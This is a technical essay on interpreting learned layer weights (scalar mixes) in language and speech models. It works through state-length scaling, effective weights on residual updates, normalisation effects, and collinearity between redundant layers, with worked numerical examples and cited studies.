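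Fayyaz and colleagues also conclude more broadly that XLNet holds linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT does, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. They compare the networks by a centre of gravity that uses compression in place of the mixing weights. For coreference, the centre is 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.8 for ELECTRA. These differences are small partly because even the worst layers have a compression well above 1, which pulls every average towards the middle of the network. For entities, though, ELECTRA's centre (6.4) is slightly earlier than BERT's (6.5), and so is its best layer. The conclusion is therefore better supported for XLNet than for ELECTRA.

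### The last layer of large speech models

Speech researchers use layer mixing heavily because the standard benchmark, SUPERB, requires it. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) used SUPERB to test 33 networks on 15 tasks, with a small task model on top of a weighted sum of frozen layers. In the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, three widely used speech networks, the last layer's states had very small values compared with those of other layers, and it received an extremely large weight. But Yang and colleagues found no useful information in the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 when they tested its layers one at a time.

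They infer that the weights both even out differences in scale between layers and pick out the informative layers. Only the second effect matters for locating an ability.

Evening out the scale may not fully explain the weights for wav2vec 2.0, since a layer with nothing useful in it does not need to be scaled up to match the others. SUPERB's weighted sum has no factor γ, and its weights must add up to one, so putting 0.9 of the weight on a layer of nearly zero vectors shrinks the rest of the sum to a tenth. If the task model trains better on smaller inputs, the last layer could gain weight because it contributes almost nothing.

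Other researchers have dealt with the problem by leaving layers out. *Boosting Self-Supervised Embeddings for Speech Enhancement* (2022) compares layer weights with the distance between a network's states for clean and noisy recordings, and reports correlations of at least 0.85 in three networks. For wav2vec 2.0, the comparison omits the last two layers because an earlier study had found them unusual. This removes the outliers, but the analyst has to know beforehand which layers to exclude.

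### How state lengths grow in language models

Most current language models are pre-norm transformers, in which each layer normalises its input but nothing rescales the residual stream to which the layer adds its update. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) explains why the stream gets longer. Before training, the updates all have about the same expected length, so their sum grows with each layer. After l layers, the sum is √l times as long as one update if the updates are perpendicular to each other, and l times as long if they all point the same way. Training could make later updates larger to match the growing stream, but most models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages this. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream grew rapidly and the updates more slowly.

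Growth varies between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a factor of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B over the layers analysed. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports 3.1 for GPT-J, 3.7 for Pythia and 8.8 for a Llama model over the five layers analysed, which exclude the final ones. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) write in *LayerRoPE* that the growth from the embeddings to the last layers is often several orders of magnitude.

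*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* also found that states were between 4.8 and 20.1 times longer in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama at each layer it read. Growth in length across a model's layers matters for a scalar mix, but a difference in overall scale between models does not, because γ absorbs any factor that all the layers share.

Newer designs limit the growth but may not remove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that normalises each component's output as well as its input. Its developers still expected the stream to grow with depth, so they replaced the plain sum with a weighted one. They also found that the states in early layers can be quite short. An analyst therefore has to measure the lengths for each model rather than infer them from its type.

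The growth in state length across layers hardly affects a pre-norm network's own computation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that each layer normalises its input, so its computation depends far more on the direction of a state than on its length. A scalar mix of raw states has no normalisation step, so in a pre-norm model it needs larger weights on the early layers for all layers to contribute equally. This makes abilities look shallower than they would if the states had equal length.

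### Three corrections and their costs

The most direct remedy is to normalise each layer before mixing and fit the weights again. Yang and colleagues applied layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so that all the vectors have the same length. They report that this did not affect performance on the tasks. The new weights were better for analysis, but they still corresponded only roughly to how well each layer performed on its own.

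Normalising requires a new fit and discards the differences in length between tokens at the same layer. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that these differences matter inside a pre-norm network, because an update of a given size turns a short state much more than a long one. A probe might use them too. We can keep them by dividing all of a layer's states by their average length. This only rescales each layer's states, so every mixture that was possible before is still possible.

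The second remedy needs no new fit. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Utility of Self-supervised Models for Prosody-related Tasks*, multiplied each fitted weight by the average length of its layer's states on the test data. If n_l is that average length, the effective weight is

e_l = s_l n_l / Σ_k s_k n_k.

In the example with lengths 1 and 10, this correction changes the weights from 0.91 and 0.09 to 0.5 and 0.5. The derivation above implies that dividing each layer by its average length and refitting would give the same weights, provided that both fits reach the same mixture.

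Lin and colleagues studied prosody, the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech. The corrected weights of most 12-layer networks were highest in the first few layers for reconstructing pitch and loudness, but were spread smoothly over all layers for detecting sarcasm. To test whether early layers help, they trained classifiers on three layers at a time. For sarcasm, the first two states together with layer 12, which had the highest corrected weight, gave an F1 of 70.6 with wav2vec 2.0 and 72.0 with HuBERT, compared with 66.3 and 70.0 for layers 10, 11 and 12. For judging whether a speaker sounded positive or negative, adding the early layers to the best one did slightly worse than adding its neighbours. The experiment supports their view that sarcasm detection benefits from low-level information. It does not test the correction itself, because both sets of layers included the one with the highest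 corrected weight.

An average length summarises a layer well only if its states have similar lengths, which they often do. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the last token's states in 5,918 question–answer pairs. From layer 3 upwards, the standard deviation of their length was at most 14.6% of the mean in all eight models tested. But the last token is a favourable case. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) also found much more variation in a Gemma model than in Llama and Qwen models.

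The first token of a text can have a much longer state than the other tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the first state's length reaches 310 times the usual value at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12b. In a text of 100 tokens, one state 310 times as long as the others raises the average length about fourfold, and the layer's effective weight would rise with it. We should therefore measure the lengths on the tokens that the probe reads, or use the median length.

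The third correction applies when the layers have different numbers of dimensions, so their states cannot be added directly. Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, had this problem with networks trained to recognise speakers. They gave each layer a learned matrix A_l that maps its states to a common size, and summed s_l A_l h_l over the layers. The weights s_l alone are then arbitrary, since doubling A_l and halving s_l leaves the mix unchanged. Ashihara and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the Frobenius norm of its matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

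This correction removes the ambiguity between weight and matrix but ignores the length of the states. If we double a layer's states and halve its matrix, the mix is unchanged, but the corrected weight halves. The norm also counts entries of the matrix that act on directions in which the states hardly vary. Multiplying the weight by the average length of A_l h_l, measured on data, would be better. Ashihara and colleagues describe their correction only for the speaker-recognition networks. They compare these networks with WavLM Large but mention no correction for it, although Yang and colleagues found tiny values in its last layer.

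### What normalising leaves uncorrected

Giving every state the same length does not put the useful parts of the states on the same scale. One reason is that the states of a layer may share a large common vector. Suppose every state at one layer is the same vector of length 10 plus a perpendicular part of length 1 that differs between tokens. After we scale the states to length 1, the part that differs has a length of only about 0.1. At a layer with no common vector, it has a length of 1. A probe can only use the part that differs, so the two layers contribute equally only if their weights are about 0.91 and 0.09.

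The remedy is to subtract each layer's mean vector over many tokens before measuring or normalising lengths. Layer normalisation doesn't do this, because it subtracts the mean of the entries within a single vector. Subtracting the mean vector doesn't limit what a linear probe with a bias term can compute, because the bias can make up for the constant shift.

A few very large entries have a similar effect. Language models often have "massive activations", single entries that can be thousands of times larger than the average. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that these stay roughly constant across inputs, so they can dominate the length of a state while contributing little to the differences between states. If a state has 1,000 entries of size 1 and one of size 1,000, the ordinary entries together have a length of about 32, and scaling the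 state to length 1 reduces this to 0.03. If the large entry is nearly constant, subtracting the mean vector before normalising removes most of it. Another option is to standardise every entry separately over the data, but this also enlarges entries that are mostly noise.

Such outliers can reverse a comparison of layers. Gahtan and colleagues calculated how similar the layers are within each of 16 language models, relative to a reference model whose updates have nothing in common. Only Gemma-3-12b's layers appeared less similar than the reference, by about 17%. When they normalised each token, left out the first token or removed the direction with the most variation, its layers were more similar than the reference, like those of the other models.

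Finally, the property of interest may be a small part of a long vector. In the "sheep" example, layer 3 writes the plural into the residual stream and later layers carry it along. Suppose the part of the state that encodes the plural always has length 1, while the whole state grows from length 5 at layer 3 to length 20 at layer 10. After normalising, that part has length 0.2 at layer 3 and 0.05 at layer 10, so the later layer needs four times the weight to contribute equally. Normalising therefore creates a difference between the layers that the raw states did not have. It may still be the right choice if the claim is about what the next layer reads, because that layer normalises its input too.

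With a linear probe, we don't have to choose a length. If the probe's score for a label is the dot product of a vector w with the mix, then layer l adds γ s_l (w·h_l) to the score. The standard deviation of this term over tokens shows how much the layer moves the probe's decision. It stays the same if we add the same vector to the layer's state at every token, change a part of the state that w ignores, or multiply the layer's states by c and divide its weight by c. However, this method works only for linear probes and gives a separate value for each label. The values are also hard to interpret when two layers' contributions rise and fall together, because their separate standard deviations don't show how much worse the probe would do without either one.

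## What a weight means when each layer carries the sum of earlier ones

Even when all layers' states have the same scale, each weight in a scalar mix applies to a sum. In a residual network, the state after layer 3 is the sum of the embedding and the updates from layers 1, 2 and 3, so a weight on layer 3 applies to all four. To see how much each layer's update counts, we have to rewrite the mix in terms of updates.

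### From weights on states to weights on updates

Let u_k be the update that layer k adds to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, so the state after layer l is simply

h_l = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_l.

The update u_k is part of h_k and of every later state. If we substitute this sum into the scalar mix and collect the terms, u_k picks up the weight of layer k and the weights of all the layers above it:

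m = γ (h_0 + T_1 u_1 + T_2 u_2 + … + T_L u_L), where T_k = s_k + s_{k+1} + … + s_L.

T_k is the effective weight on the update of layer k. The embedding is part of every state, so its effective weight is the sum of all the mixing weights, which is one. *M3Former* (Han, Chai and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for any list of weights, including negative ones. It also shows that the mixing weights can be recovered from the effective weights, since s_l = T_l − T_{l+1} (with T_{L+1} = 0).

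Softmax weights are positive, so T_k never rises with depth. The mixing weight s_l is the drop in effective weight after layer l. The centre of gravity also has a second meaning. Each weight s_l appears in T_1, T_2 and so on up to T_l, which makes l times in total, so

T_1 + T_2 + … + T_L = 1·s_1 + 2·s_2 + … + L·s_L = C.

Here is a worked example for a network with four layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
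|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight on the state | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Effective weight on the update (embedding for layer 0) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The centre of gravity is 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.10 = 2.6. Of the four updates, the one from layer 1 has the largest effective weight, even though the mixing weights peak sharply at layer 3, where most readers would place the ability.

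It counts most per unit of length, but how much an update adds to the mix also depends on its length. If layer 3's update is twice as long as layer 1's, it adds more (1.40 against 0.95). The lengths can change abruptly with depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the length of the updates relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers. For a linear probe, we can again measure how much each update moves the probe's decision by taking the standard deviation of γ T_k (w·u_k) over tokens.

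### What a peak means

A peak in the mixing weights marks the largest drop in effective weight. In the example, the effective weight falls from 0.70 to 0.10 between layers 3 and 4, so the mix keeps most of what the first three layers wrote and removes most of what layer 4 wrote. We would expect this if layer 3 wrote the property, but also if layer 1 wrote it and layer 4 added something that interferes with the probe.

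This helps to explain why Tenney and colleagues found the largest weights on or just after the last layers that still raised the score. With most of its weight there, a mix keeps every update that helps the probe and discounts the rest. (BERT does not carry a plain sum, so the explanation is only approximate for their networks.)

In the "sheep" example, layer 3 writes the plural and layer 11 removes it by writing its negative. The plural therefore enters the mix with the coefficient

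γ (T_3 − T_11) = γ (s_3 + s_4 + … + s_10).

The plural's contribution to the mix depends only on the total weight on layers 3 to 10. How training divides that weight depends on what else layers 4 to 10 write. If their updates interfere with the probe, training moves weight towards layer 3, which reduces the contribution of all those updates. If the updates help the probe, training moves weight towards layer 10. So a mix can peak at the layer that wrote the property, but it does so because of the updates that later layers add.

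Two simple profiles are easy to misread because each layer carries the sum of earlier ones. A mix with all its weight on the last layer gives every update an effective weight of one, although the plot looks as if only the last layer contributes. In a 12-layer network with a flat mix, the effective weight falls in even steps from 12/13 for the first update to 1/13 for the last, so the first counts twelve times as much as the last per unit of length.

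The centre of gravity equals the sum of the effective weights on the updates, which is at most L. A deep centre means the mix keeps most of the updates at nearly full weight. If layer 1 writes a property and no later layer disturbs it, the centre can lie anywhere from layer 1 to the last layer, depending on whether the later updates help or hinder the probe.

### Why a positive mix cannot isolate one update

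Isolating layer 3's update requires computing h_3 − h_2, with a weight of 1 on layer 3 and −1 on layer 2, but a softmax cannot produce a negative weight. Han and colleagues point out that a mix with positive weights that sum to one can lower the weight of an earlier update but cannot raise it above one or make it negative. The embedding has the largest effective weight and layer 1 the next largest, whatever the task.

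The probe can make up for some of this. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has so many dimensions that different layers can easily write to separate subspaces. If layer 3 writes the property in directions that the embedding and the first two layers don't write to, a linear probe can read those directions and ignore everything else in the mix. The probe's parameters then isolate layer 3's contribution, and the mixing weights don't reflect this. The restriction to positive weights causes real problems only when earlier updates interfere in the same directions.

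### Refitting on updates

An analyst who wants to know which layer wrote a property can fit the mix on updates instead of states:

m = γ (w_0 h_0 + w_1 u_1 + … + w_L u_L),

where the weights w again come from a softmax. The updates are easy to obtain, since u_l = h_l − h_{l−1} in a network with a plain running sum. The analyst can also split each update into its two parts, one from attention, which moves information between tokens, and one from the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

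Every mix of states can be written exactly as a mix of the embedding and the layer updates. To do this, we divide the effective weights (including the 1 for the embedding) by their sum, 1 + C, and multiply γ by the same number. In the four-layer example, this gives weights of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.19 and 0.03. The probe receives the same vector and makes the same predictions, but the highest weight is now on the embedding instead of layer 3. Fitting the new weights directly can also produce mixes that were impossible with states, such as one with all its weight on a single update.

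*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses updates in this way, although with a separate linear probe for each layer and no mix. It trains the probes to recognise the abstract rule behind an example, using one vocabulary for training and another for testing, then swaps the vocabularies and averages the results. The stated reason for using updates is to remove much of the information that was already in the stream before the layer.

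Some of that information can remain, because each layer computes its update from the stream. Deletion is the clearest case. In the "sheep" network, layer 11 removes the plural by adding it to the stream with a minus sign, so a probe can read the plural from layer 11's update as easily as from layer 3's. A mix could therefore put all its weight on layer 11, even though that layer removes the property. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of deletion in real networks, where the output weights of some neurons point almost opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and write back something like its negative.

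Refitting can also hide the contribution of an earlier layer. If the probe cannot read the plural until layer 5 has reworked what layer 3 wrote, a mix of updates favours layer 5, just as the expected layer does. A mix of states also misses layer 3's contribution. Both mixes describe only the token that the probe reads. Layer 3 got the plural from "those", so an earlier layer may have computed it at that token.

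The correction for scale also has to be redone using the lengths of the updates. Even then, the results may barely change. In three experiments, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) compared probes on the residual stream with probes on the separate updates from attention and feed-forward parts, and found extremely similar results. If a property can be read from many successive updates, refitting the mix will not identify the layer that first wrote it.

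### Networks that normalise the sum

The derivation is exact for pre-norm transformers because they never normalise the stream itself, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out. Architectures that use learned coefficients instead of the plain sum are exceptions. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (Zhang, 2026) lists several.

BERT, the subject of most published layer profiles, works differently. Each layer adds to the stream twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward part, and normalises the whole sum after each addition. It uses layer normalisation, followed by a learned gain for each entry and a learned bias.

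In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) show that a BERT state is still a sum of the outputs of the model's components, but with each output rescaled. Every later normalisation multiplies the output by its gains and divides it by its standard deviation. The sum also includes a term for the biases and subtracted means, which makes up as much as 23% of the final state in BERT-base.

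To see what this does to the effective weights, suppose that each layer shrinks everything it inherits by the same factor r, and let u_k be the update after its own layer has normalised it. The effective weights then follow the rule T_k = s_k + r T_{k+1}. For the mix in the four-layer example, they are:

| | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 (plain sum) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
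| r = 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The effective weights on the updates peak at layer 2 when r = 0.8 and at layer 3, where the mixing weights also peak, when r = 0.5. The more each layer shrinks the sum it receives, the better the mixing weights work as weights on updates. BERT has no single value of r, because the standard deviations differ between tokens and the gains differ between the entries of a vector.

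Mickus and colleagues found that the input embedding's share of the state falls to 0.045 by the last layer of BERT-base. Part of this decline would also happen in a plain sum, because later outputs add to the total. They caution that the terms of their sum are not independent, since the scaling factors depend on the size of earlier states.

Subtracting neighbouring states does not recover the update in BERT either. If a layer shrinks the old state to 0.8 of its length and adds something new, the difference is the new part minus 0.2 times the old state. A probe could read old information from that last term. An analyst should therefore record the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts before the addition, then rescale them using the later gains and standard deviations.

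The analyst also cannot simply delete the normalisations. *TNCSE* (2025) tried this on SimCSE-BERT, a version of BERT trained to represent whole sentences, whose final states nearly always have a length between 14 and 16. Results got worse as the researchers removed normalisations from more of the last layers, and without those in the last six, the model could barely tell meanings apart.

### Normalised states in the analyst's own data

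Analysts can also break the plain sum themselves, by normalising the states before they fit the mix. If they divide each layer's states by their average length n_l, the effective weight on an update becomes

T_k = s_k/n_k + s_{k+1}/n_{k+1} + … + s_L/n_L.

Suppose the weights in the four-layer example came from such a fit, and the average lengths were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Relative to the embedding, the effective weights on the four updates would be 0.84, 0.69, 0.53 and 0.06, so the early updates would outweigh the later ones by more than before. If the analyst normalises each token separately, the effective weights also differ between tokens.

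For a probe on one layer, the choice between raw and normalised states makes little difference. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained probes to recover the links of a sentence's syntax tree from both kinds of state in a pre-norm model. The best probes recovered 77.6% of the links from raw states and 77.4% from normalised ones. The gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only for the deepest states, where the raw states grow sharply in length. The choice matters more for a mix, because a mix adds states from different depths.

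The software sometimes normalises one of the states without the analyst noticing. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to extract states, returns a list with the embedding and one state per layer. According to its documentation page *Model outputs*, some models normalise or otherwise process the last state before returning it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) checked the library's code for Llama and Qwen2 models and found that the last state came after the model's final normalisation, while all the states between the embedding and the last layer were the raw residual stream.

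That study used one layer at a time, and only one of its tests used the last layer, whereas a scalar mix over all layers always includes it. Suppose the raw stream has a length of 400 after the last layer and the final normalisation reduces this to 64, the usual length of a 4,096-entry vector before the learned gains are applied. A weight of 0.10 on the last state then adds only 0.016 to the effective weight of every update.

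The error is worse when the mixing weights are refitted on layer updates. Subtracting the previous state from this last state gives 0.16 times the last layer's update minus 0.84 times the whole earlier stream. The last layer's apparent update is then mostly a negative copy of what all the other layers added, and a probe could read almost any property from it. The analyst can avoid this by recording the last layer's output before the final normalisation, or by leaving that layer out of the mix.

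## Redundant layers and weights that are not unique

If two layers hold nearly the same information, a probe can take it from either one, so very different weights lead to almost the same predictions. Training still returns a single set of weights, but small amounts of noise may determine which one. Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

### A worked example with two layers

Suppose a probe gets one number from each of two layers, x_1 = y + e_1 and x_2 = y + e_2. Here y is the target, and e_1 and e_2 are noise unrelated to it, with variances v_1 = 1.0 and v_2 = 1.1 and covariance c. If the mix gives weight s to layer 1 and 1 − s to layer 2, it contains the whole target whatever s is, so the best weights are the ones that leave the least noise. The variance of the noise in the mix is

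V(s) = s²v_1 + (1 − s)²v_2 + 2s(1 − s)c,

and it is smallest at

s* = (v_2 − c) / (v_1 + v_2 − 2c).

If the two noises are independent, c is 0 and the best weight on layer 1 is 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. If they correlate at 0.95, as they might in neighbouring layers, then c = 0.95 · √(1.0 · 1.1) = 0.996 and the best weight on layer 1 rises to 0.97. Layer 2 then looks almost useless from its weight, yet it carries the same target with only 10% more noise variance. The lopsided mix is also hardly better than a 50/50 split, with a noise variance of 1.000 instead of 1.023, a reduction of about 2%.

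We can see why by rewriting the first formula as

V(s) = V(s*) + (s − s*)² · Var(e_1 − e_2).

Moving weight away from the best split increases the error by an amount that depends on how much the two layers differ. The variance of their difference is 2.1 with independent noise but only 0.107 with correlated noise. If the layers were identical, it would be zero and every split would be equally good. When the variance is small, the error changes little near the best split, so the fitted weights can easily favor the wrong layer. With correlated, normally distributed noise and training sets of only 50 examples, the best fit gives more than half the weight to layer 2, the noisier layer, in about one set in seven.

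The same holds for any number of layers. With squared error, moving away from the best weights raises the loss by the mean squared change in the probe's output (or by more, if the best mix leaves some layers out). Weights that produce the same output therefore give the same loss, even if their plots look very different.

Neuroscientists use the same formula to predict brain activity from the layers of a neural network. In *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024) train one regression per layer and combine the predictions with positive weights that sum to one. Their method assigns 0.5 to each of two identical inputs, but only because the software breaks ties evenly. They consider the weights readily interpretable as the importance of each layer. This interpretation is risky when two layers are nearly but not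 exactly tied, because the software may then return a split like 97/3. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) summarises such weights by their centre of mass, which is another name for the centre of gravity.

Fitted mixes often look smoother than 97/3. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, the weights mostly formed smooth curves over depth, although the probe had no information about the order of the layers. The paper takes this as a sign that BERT adds and removes useful information gradually. But a smooth curve does not show that the data determined its shape, because redundancy would produce one too. Neighbouring layers with nearly equal states give their weights nearly equal gradients, so weights that start out equal stay close together.

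### Large weights on layers without the signal

A layer that carries the signal can get almost no weight, and a layer without the signal can get a large weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed the second effect for classifiers of brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor picks up the signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, with weights 1 and −1, so the second sensor gets an equally large weight even though it contains no signal.

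Positive weights can mislead in the same way. In another of their examples, one channel correlates with the class label at 0.83 and the other at essentially zero (0.04 in the sample). The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the label at 0.92. The second channel gets this weight because its noise tends to move in the opposite direction to the first channel's noise, so adding the two cancels part of it.

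Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they describe how to extract a signal from the data. To find out where the signal appears, we need the corresponding pattern, which describes how strongly each input varies with the extracted signal. For a matrix of weights W, the patterns are

A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹,

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_ŝ that of the outputs. With a single output ŷ, the pattern value of input l is simply

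a_l = Cov(x_l, ŷ) / Var(ŷ).

In the example with weights 1 and 2, the pattern is proportional to 1 and 0, which correctly identifies the channel with the signal. In our two-layer example with correlated noise, the weights of 0.97 and 0.03 become a pattern of 1 and 1, because both layers carry the target at full strength.

Haufe and colleagues also tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each. The classifier's weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Penalising large weights during training raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76, while the patterns estimated by the method had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. The researchers warn that such penalties do not make weights interpretable, since simpler weights do not imply a simpler pattern.

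A softmax mix cannot subtract one layer from another, but the probe can if the two layers use different directions. Suppose layer 1 holds the signal plus interference in one direction of the state, and layer 2 holds only the interference, in another direction. The mix gives each layer a weight of 0.5, and the probe subtracts the second direction from the first, which cancels the interference. Layer 2 therefore has half the weight even though it holds no information about the property.

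Requiring positive weights also makes some profiles more lopsided. If the noises in the two-layer example correlate at 0.99, the best unrestricted weights are 2.64 and −1.64, with a noise variance of 0.94. The best positive mix puts all the weight on layer 1, with a variance of 1.0. Above a correlation of about 0.95, the best positive mix always gives layer 2 no weight.

To apply the transformation to a scalar mix with a linear probe w, we can take x_l = w·h_l for each layer and calculate its covariance with the probe's output. The result grows with the length of the states, so layers still have to be on the same scale. It also covers only the direction w. Calculating the output's covariance with every entry of the state avoids that limit, but gives a whole vector per layer instead of one number. Most importantly, a pattern shows only where a property is readable, so layers 3 to 10 of the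 "sheep" network would all have the same pattern value.

### How redundant the layers of language models are

The running sum makes the layers of a residual network similar by construction. Gahtan and colleagues measured the similarity on 10,000 passages of text with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If H and H′ hold two layers' states, with one row per passage and the mean of each column subtracted, then

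CKA = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H′ᵀH′‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. CKA is 1 if one layer's states are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. From it they calculate an "effective depth", which works out as 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer with itself.

Even in the reference model, where layers add unrelated updates of equal size, layers 20 and 21 share 20 of their 21 updates, so their CKA is 20/21, or about 0.95. With L layers, the reference model has an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Fifteen of the 16 language models had effective depths 20% to 44% lower than that. The models with 7 billion or more parameters had effective depths between 1.15 and 2.30, although they have 32 to 64 layers.

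Copies of these models with random parameters had similar effective depths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effective depth was about 1.5 after training and 1.1 with random parameters. The low values therefore don't show that the trained models use only one or two layers. Gahtan and colleagues treat the measure as a description of the accumulated states, which can be very similar even if every layer does something different. As a result, anyone fitting a mix of layers in a residual network will normally face collinearity.

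Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer turns a token's state in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made small and fairly equal turns, close to an idealised path of about 26 degrees per layer. Deeper models in the same family made smaller turns. From about 200 training runs, they estimated that the error due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

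Liu and colleagues conclude that most middle layers work like an ensemble. Each layer makes a similar correction with its own error, and adding layers averages the errors out. If this is right, many properties are not computed in any single layer. The inverse law alone does not establish the ensemble account, because a network that refines its states along a smooth path can follow the same law. Liu and colleagues favour the ensemble account partly because updates from neighbouring layers point in quite different directions and partly because of experiments on small artificial networks.

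Whether a layer is redundant also depends on what it is needed for. Csordás and colleagues ran ten school maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B, repeated the run with one layer skipped, and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network affected later layers much less than skipping one in the first half. When they skipped a layer only for earlier tokens, layers in the second half had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, apart from a few at the very top. Yet the late layers were just as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. They infer that the second half mostly refines that prediction, with each layer working largely independently of the others.

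They also trained linear maps from the states of a small Qwen 2.5 model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads much the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) turns some of these measures into numbers, such as the index of the first layer whose provisional top five predictions overlap with the final ones by more than 0.3. This index is also called effective depth, but it has little to do with the quantity that Gahtan and colleagues calculate.

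*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed single layers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have 80 layers each, and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. Removing one of the first few layers from a model severely damaged its predictions. After those, the damage grew with depth, so the paper calls the shallower layers more redundant. These results don't necessarily contradict Csordás and colleagues, who also found the late layers important for predicting the next token. Their low figures were for the late layers' effect on later layers and later tokens.

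*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that redundancy depends on the task. They removed seven or nine layers from each of three 8-billion-parameter models, choosing layers to preserve either the model's prediction of ordinary text or its answers to commonsense questions. The text criterion mostly removed a block of middle-to-late layers, while the question criterion removed layers from more scattered positions. With the simplest search method, removing seven layers from Llama 3.1 8B raised its average perplexity from 10.3 to 21.0 under the text criterion and to 166 under the question criterion. A published list of redundant layers is therefore a poor guide to which layers are redundant for the property an analyst is probing.

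### Checks for redundancy

The most direct check is to measure how similar the layers are as inputs to the probe. CKA is not ideal for this because it ignores rotations. A scalar mix passes all the layers to the same probe, so two layers with a CKA of 1 may not be interchangeable in the mix. With a linear probe, we can calculate w·h_l for every layer on held-out tokens, subtract the average for each label, and correlate the remainders across layers. In the two-layer example, this gives the noise correlation of 0.95. A correlation that high suggests that the data barely determine how the weight is divided between the layers.

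Another check is to leave a layer out of the mix, refit the probe and the remaining weights, and compare the scores on held-out data. The network stays intact, so later layers cannot compensate for the loss as they can after ablation. With independent noise, dropping either of the two layers roughly doubles the noise variance. With correlated noise, dropping layer 1 raises the variance by 10%, and dropping layer 2 raises it by about 0.01%.

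Dropping one layer at a time can miss a property that many layers share. In the "sheep" network, we could drop any one of layers 3 to 10 without loss, but if we dropped all eight, the probe could no longer read the plural. Kim and colleagues make the related point that the effects of removing layers are generally not additive. An analyst should therefore also drop groups of neighbouring layers.

Grouping layers also makes the weights more stable. In the "sheep" network, the total weight on layers 3 to 10 is close to 1 however training divides it among them. But grouping supports only a coarser claim, such as "somewhere in layers 3 to 10". The analyst should choose the groups based on the similarities between layers, before looking at the weights. The problem remains at the edges of groups, where the last layer of one group may be nearly the same as the first layer of the next.

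Variance partitioning divides up the probe's performance instead of its weights. The unique share of a layer is the R² (the proportion of the target's variance that a model explains) with all layers, minus the R² without that layer. What several layers can each explain counts as shared. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the shared part too. They add the layers one by one in every possible order and give each layer its average improvement. Here are the results for the two-layer example, with a target variance of 1:

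| | Independent noise | Noise correlated at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.97 and 0.03 |
| R² with both layers | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| Unique to layer 1 | 0.180 | 0.024 |
| Unique to layer 2 | 0.156 | 0.000 |
| Shared | 0.320 | 0.476 |
| Shapley shares of the total | 52% and 48% | 52% and 48% |

With correlated noise, the two layers share nearly all the explained variance, but the weights do not show this. The Shapley shares are the same in both columns and reflect that the two layers are almost equally good, but they still do not locate a computation. In the "sheep" network, each of the eight layers would get a share of one eighth, and the average depth would again be 6.5.

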